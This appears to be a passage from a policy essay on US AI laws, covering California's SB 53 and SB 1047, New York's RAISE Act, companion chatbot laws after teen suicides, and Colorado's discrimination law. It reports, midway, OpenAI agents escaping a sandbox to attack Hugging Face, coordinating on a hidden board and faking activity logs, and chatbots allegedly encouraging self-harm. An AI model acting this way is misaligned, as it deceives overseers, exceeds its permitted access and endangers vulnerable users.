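Legislators then weakened the bill. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that they removed a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. Amendments in September required developers to describe their approach to testing, rather than their testing procedures "in specific detail." The amendments also redirected incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters like wildfires and earthquakes.

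Lobbying also narrowed what companies have to report, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. When hackers steal a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer must tell the state only if the theft results in death or injury. Winshell (2025) explained in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also limited which whistleblowers the law protects. The final text covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to discover a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

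The table compares SB 1047 with the final law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of disaster | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
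| Safety plan | Publish a plan that meets a legal standard of reasonable care | Publish a plan and follow it, but choose what it promises |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on risks and testing |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and every copy it controls | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved in risk assessments |
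| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Risks from internal use | Same safeguards as for release, except during training and testing | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duty |
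| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None; an existing department recommends updates each year |

SB 53 is slightly stronger than a pure disclosure law, because a company that breaks its own safety plan can be fined. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Several opponents of SB 1047 were friendlier to SB 53. Meta called it a step towards regulation that balances safety and innovation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". OpenAI still had concerns but didn't fight as hard as it had the year before. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53.

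### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own binding bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The votes were 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

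Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December, then proposed replacing almost all of the New York bill's text with that of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the two sides initially seemed deadlocked, with Hochul treating this as her best offer. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes to it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that Hochul could also have killed the bill by not acting on it before the year ended. The lopsided votes in June therefore gave its sponsors less leverage than they might seem to.

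The deal removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The legislators did get some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and New York will set up an office to monitor AI development. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the law because it largely matched California's and would spare companies a patchwork of rules.

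Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an order meant to discourage such state laws. On 27 March 2026 she signed the agreed changes, which also postponed enforcement to 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

### Why the second attempt succeeded

SB 53 had little more support in the legislature than SB 1047. The Senate vote in favor fell from 30 to 29, while the Assembly vote rose from 48 to 59. The decisive change was that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, so any explanation of the later bill's success has to account for why he signed it.

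The most convincing explanation for why SB 53 became law after the earlier bill was vetoed is that it imposed weaker duties. It left out the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits, all of which companies had fought. New York offers somewhat similar evidence. Its Senate passed a bill with a binding limit almost unanimously, but the governor agreed to sign it only once the limit was removed.

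The drop in industry opposition also mattered, but it resulted mostly from the weaker duties. According to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans, so they had to change little, and the bill made their less careful competitors publish plans too. The industry therefore probably had little reason to spend heavily on stopping it.

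Better evidence probably helped as well. Newsom had asked for a more scientific basis for regulation, and the expert report provided one. Wiener's office also pointed out that companies' own tests were finding big jumps in dangerous capabilities. But evidence of greater danger would normally justify stricter rules, and the rules became much weaker. The evidence may have made it easier for Newsom to sign some law, while the companies' resistance determined how strict it could be.

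Softer wording is the weakest explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. The new title emphasised transparency, but the text of SB 53 is, if anything, more explicit about catastrophe. It uses "catastrophic risk" throughout, where SB 1047 used "critical harm", and it includes an AI "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a disaster might happen. Newsom signed it without apparent difficulty, so he seems to have objected more to what SB 1047 would have made companies do than to the kind of danger it described.

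These cases are evidence against the claim that only documented harm moves lawmakers. Three states adopted transparency laws about catastrophes that hadn't happened, and legislators in two of them voted for binding limits. The cases fit better with the weaker claim that documented harm makes binding rules easier to enact. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which set binding rules for companion chatbots after the deaths of teenagers. But those rules also threatened the industry's business much less than SB 1047 had, which may be part of why he signed them.

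### Whether the advocates gave up too much

One objection is that the advocates won only by giving up what mattered. *California’s newly signed AI law*, a critical press article, says that companies need only describe how they use industry standards, and that nobody specifies the standards or independently verifies the result. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a related criticism from a free-market perspective. It raises the concern that companies will file regular risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and that real warnings will be overlooked among the routine filings.

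SB 53's first big test came six months after it took effect, in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to their hacking test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and that 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. On 10 August a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

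The reason is that most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a full-scale catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But it excludes behaviour during tests designed to elicit such deception, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI's test was exempt. That reading is debatable, since the company was measuring its models' hacking skill rather than trying to provoke them into deceiving it. Even if the test wasn't exempt, OpenAI might have argued that the faked logs didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

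Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text supports this view. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That requirement might have mattered, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the public heard about the attack.

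It is less clear that SB 1047 would have *prevented* the attack. Its ban on dangerous uses exempted "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, as Nathan Calvin of Encode suggests, but he is not a neutral source, since Encode helped sponsor SB 53 and he previously worked for a sponsor of SB 1047. A yearly audit could also have missed a weakness in one test. The duty to take reasonable care would probably have done more, by giving OpenAI a financial reason to contain its agents properly.

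But the advocates couldn't have won a binding law in 2025. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, which means 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had won only 48. The legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades. If the advocates had refused to compromise, California would most likely have ended up with no frontier AI law. Accepting SB 53 was therefore reasonable, even though it meant giving up the parts of SB 1047 that would have been most useful in 2026.

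Defenders of the compromise also argue that disclosure prepares the way for stronger rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, and the paper says the law should not be "the final chapter". One of the contributors also led Newsom's expert group, so they are partly defending their own approach.

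So far the evidence has mostly come from elsewhere. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Outside researchers could investigate only as far as OpenAI allowed, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027.

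Still, legislators tried to fill the gap in the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which created a state-recognised system of independent AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws. The California bills partly revive the outside audits proposed in SB 1047, which would have gone further by requiring every frontier developer to hire an auditor.

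On 7 December legislators introduced two much stronger bills, which Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would assign state evaluators to large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would let the same office limit how much computing power companies devote to frontier research and delay their internal use of models that automate AI research. Both go beyond SB 1047, which would have let developers decide whether a model was safe enough and let the attorney general sue if they were wrong.

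Both bills would add powers to an office that SB 53 had already put in charge of frontier incidents, which gives the stepping-stone argument some support. But the attack on Hugging Face did at least as much to prompt them, and it demonstrated a capability that would have alarmed legislators even without SB 53. Neither bill has passed, and Congress could still override them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign them.

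## Teenagers' deaths and the companion chatbot laws

The companion chatbot laws are the best evidence that documented harm leads lawmakers to act. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued an AI company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Within a year New York and California had regulated companion chatbots, and in the first seven months of 2026 states adopted 16 more chatbot laws. Congress also took up the issue, but the House and Senate couldn't agree on a bill.

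### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, described the months before his death to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). Sewell had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Garcia alleges that its chatbots drew him into sexual role-play, acted as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she says, the chatbot never told him to seek help from a person, and the app had no way of alerting an adult. On the night he died, the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it.

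Garcia, a lawyer, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which holds a licence to the technology. By her account, this was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' messages. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the messages were speech "at this stage", according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive them, so the constitutional question stayed open. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway let the wrongful death claim and several others go forward and dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

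At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. Conway therefore didn't find that a chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. No jury will decide that question either, because Google and Character.AI later settled with Garcia and other parents on undisclosed terms, according to *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star.

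Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, aged 16, before the jump in searches for AI regulation. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his "closest confidant" over months and thousands of interactions. His father, Matthew Raine, told the Senate in his *Written Testimony* (2025) that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching" Adam "towards suicide".

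The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) treats ChatGPT as a defective product. Two of its seven claims are for strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for an unsafe design or a missing warning even if it wasn't careless. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court appears to have ruled on the facts.

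Both sets of allegations are serious. The chat records are evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they can't show whether either boy would have lived if he had never used a chatbot.

### From lawsuit to law

| Step | Sewell Setzer | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit and national press coverage | October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| Company announces safeguards | October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
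| Parent testifies to the Senate | 16 September 2025 | 16 September 2025 |
| Newsom signs California's SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 13 October 2025 |
| Outcome in court | Settlement on undisclosed terms | No known ruling on the facts |

For almost eight months, hardly anyone outside Sewell's family knew about his death. The lawsuit over his death made it a national story, and the companies reacted before any legislature did. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about how it hoped to improve its safeguards, such as by making emergency services easier to reach, according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025).

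Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The bill was close to its final votes when the Raine story broke at the end of August, and Newsom signed it 48 days after the Raines filed their suit. This is roughly how Kingdon thought laws get made, with a proposal already waiting when the public starts paying attention. New York had put its own rules into that spring's state budget, before the public had heard of Adam Raine. His death didn't prompt either law, although it probably made SB 243 harder to veto.

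According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the Senate hearing in September was Congress's first major hearing on chatbot safety. Three parents testified, followed by representatives of Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. Garcia asked Congress to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot messages to children, and to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data. She said Character Technologies had refused to let her see Sewell's last messages because it considered them trade secrets.

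Garcia and the Raines had an existing movement to build on. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths had been lobbying for years, and they quickly took up AI as well. According to the Star, Julianna Arnold's 17-year-old daughter died after a man she met on Instagram gave her fentanyl. Arnold went on to lead Parents Rise, a group that campaigns on both social media and AI.

Many politicians were also ashamed of how they had handled social media. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told Semafor that leaders had wrongly trusted social media companies, and that protecting children was the one part of AI policy with strong bipartisan agreement. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that parenting "is where the AI revolution is most real to people". The quick response to chatbots came partly from a decade of argument about social media. Lawmakers might respond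 more slowly to a new kind of harm that didn't remind them of an earlier failure.

Another advantage of documented harm is that an injured person can sue without waiting for a new law, while nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. State governments have also used existing laws. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company in May because one of its chatbots had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over the way they promoted ChatGPT. These lawsuits are enforcement, the highest step on the scale of influence.

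### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators have to do several things:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services
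- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they refer users to crisis services

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Unlike SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, the law sets binding limits on how a product behaves.

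Several of the bill's early supporters thought the final version was too weak. Many advocacy groups withdrew their endorsement after the industry won exemptions for smart speakers and video games, among other changes, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science.

SB 243 also fits Sewell's case better than Adam's. If Garcia's account is accurate, the law would have required Character.AI to refer Sewell to a crisis service and to take steps against the sexual role-play, provided it knew he was a minor. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT had already directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, another referral might have made no difference. His parents say the chatbot also encouraged him to depend on it. A ban on self-harm content in SB 243 might have covered some of what they describe, but the law has no general rule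 against encouraging dependence.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who later questioned whether companies were complying with SB 53. AB 1064 would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging things like self-harm, violence or sexual activity. Newsom objected that its sweeping restrictions might end up shutting minors out of these products altogether, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*.

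He had some reason to worry. Language models generate replies partly at random, and JCOTS notes that even their developers can't know in advance how one will answer. A cautious lawyer might conclude that almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of saying something harmful. But about two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, the company Garcia had sued, announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This went further than the new law required, presumably because the company feared more lawsuits.

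AB 1064 can be roughly compared with SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Technology companies lobbied hard against both bills, and Newsom objected to how each defined what it covered. He vetoed AB 1064 even though its supporters could point to children who had died, whereas the victims in the case for SB 1047 were hypothetical. Each time, he signed a milder bill on the same subject. Documented harm didn't save a bill that would have cost the industry a lot, which suggests that cost explains much of whether a governor will sign a bill. The deaths may still have influenced what became law, because the chatbot law he signed contains firmer duties than the frontier law.

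### Eighteen laws and their exemptions

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills introduced in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. The New York and California laws of 2025 bring the total to 18. Only three states had laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models by then. The number of chatbot laws could rise by the end of the year, since some legislatures, including California's, finish their work later.

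Several states used SB 243 as a model. Most of the proposals require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, refer users in crisis to help and avoid posing as licensed professionals. Ten of the laws passed in 2026 have special rules for minors. Some legislators focused on children because President Trump's order against state AI laws exempted child safety.

McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, as these bills spread, technology companies tried to write the rules to exempt some of their most important products. Such exemptions matter a lot because teenagers mostly confide in general-purpose chatbots. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds that JCOTS cites, 79% had used an AI companion, and most of them preferred ChatGPT. In America, 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and only 9% use Character.AI. A law that covers only products sold as companions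 would miss most of the conversations that worried legislators.

Many of the laws also depend on vague phrases like "reasonable efforts" and "technically feasible". States generally have no technical agency that could define them, and attorneys general have many other consumer cases. Eighteen laws in less than two years is impressive, but it is too early to know how much difference they have made.

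### Congress agrees on the problem

Members of Congress from both parties say they want to protect children from chatbots, but they want to do it in incompatible ways, as they did with social media. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The bill would have required platforms to design their products to be less harmful to minors, but the House never voted on it.

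On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117. The House used a fast procedure that requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, and the bill passed that threshold by 11 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, calls this the first time the full House had voted on children's online safety. The bill's chatbot rules resemble part of SB 243. Chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human, give minors information about crisis services and remind them to take a break after three hours.

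The House bill left out a duty of care, a general legal obligation on platforms to prevent harms to minors such as depression and eating disorders. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" on a list of dangers that includes sexual exploitation and drug sales. KOSA's supporters in the Senate thought this would let companies avoid responsibility. A week before the vote, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Other senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

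Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes opposing objections to the bill, so an amendment that satisfies one critic is likely to upset another. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, thought the bill would help social media companies defend themselves in court. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, thought it gave officials unprecedented power to reshape the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that platforms would collect more identity documents and face scans to work out who was a teenager.

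On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee responded to the House with four bills of its own, some of them about chatbots. It approved KOSA unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). This version would require social media platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026), an idea the House had dropped.

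Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, a separate and much stricter Senate bill, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require companion apps to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April while bereaved parents watched, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The vote was 22 to 0, despite what Hawley, in Fox News's *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports objections from civil liberties groups that some of the bill's language was too broad.

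Days before that vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed a less strict alternative, the CHATBOT Act, under which companies would set up family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots. OpenAI supported it. The Raines, Garcia and another parent, Mandi Furniss, wrote to senators that they didn't want weaker proposals to displace the GUARD Act, and criticised those that relied on "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*.

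More bills followed. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes one that John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another from July. All of them had sponsors from both parties. The parents had persuaded nearly everyone, but that support gave senators little reason to back a colleague's bill instead of their own.

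Neither the GUARD Act nor the KIDS Act appears to have moved any further by early December 2026. In May, PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported that the full Senate hadn't scheduled a vote, and no later step is on record. Both bills will expire if they haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

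On the scale of influence, the deaths have produced binding limits in many states, where the weak claim about documented harm holds up well. In Congress, the same parents' accounts of the same deaths have so far produced only attention. That attention is considerable and includes unanimous committee votes, but a senator risks very little by voting for a bill while the other chamber is blocking it.

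### How strong the evidence is

Chatbots may have contributed to some deaths without raising the overall number of suicides. Pew found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, and some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Cases such as the more than 50 psychological crises that the *New York Times* documented can show that chatbots responded dangerously to people in distress, but not how many people would have been safe without chatbots.

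JCOTS found "little scientific evidence" that particular chatbot features cause emotional harm across the population, though more studies were finding a correlation. Researchers have mostly studied small or unrepresentative samples for short periods, while companies have kept changing the products.

In a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages between chatbots and 19 users, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases where users disclosed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. But all 19 users had reported severe psychological harm from chatbots, so their messages are not a sound basis for estimating the danger to ordinary users.

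Another study avoided this problem by testing the products. Researchers posed as teenagers in crisis while talking to 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time. The study didn't measure what happens to real teenagers, but it is good evidence that companion apps were worse at a task that other companies' chatbots largely handled well. Requiring a crisis protocol therefore looks justified even if chatbots turn out to cause few suicides.

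There is also some causal evidence, though of milder effects. In an experiment with 3,000 people, those who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them uncritically were less satisfied with their real social interactions afterwards. By contrast, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness eased depression and anxiety over two months, though the benefit was negligible after three months.

JCOTS still recommended a law. Researchers have studied social media for many years and still disagree about its effect on teenagers' mental health, partly because the companies hold the data. Waiting for proof about chatbots could leave a generation of users without safeguards. The commission proposed requiring basic safeguards now, making companies report incidents, and reviewing the law after a year. Defenders of SB 53 make much the same argument about frontier models.

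Yet lawmakers don't seem to have applied the same standard of proof in both areas. Newsom criticised SB 1047 for lacking enough evidence about what AI systems could do, but 18 chatbot laws passed despite thin evidence about the chatbots' effects. A named child and a transcript seem to persuade legislators more than a probability does. The strategists' claim rests on this psychological difference, and the chatbot laws support it.

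In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, urges policymakers to "avoid moral panic". Ambrose argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children, and that legislators are now copying social media rules that didn't work. ITIF opposes banning chatbots for minors, checking every user's age and making "scapegoats" of features like sycophancy. It would rather let parents mark a child's device once, so that apps with age-restricted content could recognise a minor without collecting everyone's documents.

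The disagreement is smaller than the phrase "moral panic" suggests. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other recent events show "a clear need" for effective rules, and wants chatbots to respond properly to children who express suicidal thoughts, which is the core of SB 243. The main dispute is over bans and age checks, where ITIF's case is fairly strong, and over addictive or flattering design, where it is weaker. The experiment on sycophancy gives at least some reason to think that flattery does harm.

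### Whether child-safety rules help with larger risks

AI safety advocates have a stake in these laws because any rule that gets governments to inspect AI systems might later help with catastrophic risks. Anton Leicht, the commentator who opposes a mass movement for AI safety, thought in 2025 that legislators would probably waste the opportunity created by the outcry over Adam Raine. In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht predicted that companies would offer narrow fixes, such as age checks and parental controls, which would use up the political momentum.

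Leicht has three objections to such fixes. Children get around them by lying about their age or borrowing an adult's account. Strict rules can also push users to less responsible products, as happened when visitors to mainstream pornography sites moved to worse ones. And when something goes wrong, the company can blame the child or the parents for evading the system. The underlying problem remains that companies are building very persuasive machines, and adults are vulnerable to them too. Leicht would use the attention to start on federal rules for frontier AI, perhaps with private regulators that the government licenses and supervises.

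Leicht was largely right about what the laws would contain. Most of the state bills deal with disclosures, crisis referrals and minors, and OpenAI backed the Senate bill built around parental controls. So far, he has been too pessimistic about whether momentum would last. California acted weeks after his warning, and a first narrow law doesn't seem to have satisfied legislators elsewhere, who followed with about 100 more bills.

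Transformer sets out a more hopeful view, in which a government that can require tests for one danger could later add tests for others, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The original version of AB 1064 would have required safety audits of AI models. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which lobbied for it, compares this to testing a car seat before parents can buy it. Weiss also believes that concern about children got people in Washington talking about safety when politicians were mainly talking about beating China.

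Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would instead start with federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier AI companies, and include risks to children as one part of them. He fears that otherwise companies will face a patchwork of laws that each cover a different danger and leave gaps between them.

California's laws show the problem Brundage worried about. Chatbot companies will report crisis referrals to a suicide prevention office, while frontier developers report dangerous incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI must report to both, but neither office is required to review its models as a whole. AB 1064 once included audits that might have connected the two subjects, but legislators removed them before the bill reached Newsom.

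A test for how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager measures something different from a test for hacking or deception. But both kinds of testing could use the same independent auditors, legal right to inspect models, and officials who understand them. Few of the chatbot laws create any of these. JCOTS, which recommended that Virginia pass an AI law, acknowledges that the state has no agency with the technical expertise to carry one out properly.

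Some people have moved from one subject to the other, which may matter more than the text of the laws. Bauer-Kahan, for example, wrote AB 1064 and the December 2026 bill on state evaluators, though the attack on Hugging Face explains the second bill better than her chatbot work does.

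## Three other present harms: discrimination, sexual deepfakes and data centres

Documented harm from companion chatbots led to laws within a year or so, but the results for other people hurt by AI have varied much more. Colorado passed a law against biased hiring and lending software in 2024, then replaced it with a weaker one before it took effect. Congress passed a law on fake nude images almost unanimously. Communities angry about electricity bills and water have stopped many data centres, but their rules don't affect how companies build or test AI models.

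### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado adopted the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted algorithmic discrimination, where the use of an AI system leads to unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. A company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

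The act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which meant one about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems and deployers (the employers, landlords and others who use them) had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination.

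Because "reasonable care" is vague, the act told companies how to show it. If the attorney general sued a deployer, the court would presume it had been careful, unless the evidence showed otherwise, provided it had met its other duties under the act. The main ones were to:

- run a programme for managing the risk of discrimination
- assess each system's impact every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change
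- tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in the decision
- give anyone it turned down the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal, to a human if technically feasible

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). On the scale of influence, the act was a binding limit, at least formally.

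Legislators had good evidence that software can discriminate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program used patients' expected costs to estimate their needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the program rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

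It is much harder to show that software discriminated against a particular person. The best-known attempt is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued in February 2023, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 a judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, though Mobley only had to clear a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

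Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from unintentional bias, HR Dive reports. According to Law360, a judge ruled that the company doesn't have to hand over the results of its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege protects them. No court appears to have decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Rejected applicants usually have only a form letter to show lawmakers, unlike Adam Raine's parents, who could show senators what a chatbot had written to their son.

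### Objections, delays and a weaker law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act but explained his reservations in a letter. He worried that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and counted on legislators to improve the act before it took effect in February 2026. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, complained that the act's definition of AI could describe all software. The association also argued that people who couldn't tell whether an AI system had discriminated against them would appeal every decision they disliked.

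The complaint about the definition had some merit. The act exempted calculators and spreadsheets only if they weren't a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but in that case the act didn't cover them anyway. A landlord who ranked tenants with a spreadsheet might reasonably have wondered what to do. The complaint about appeals was weaker. Appeals would cost companies money, but people who can't see how a system works have few other ways to challenge it.

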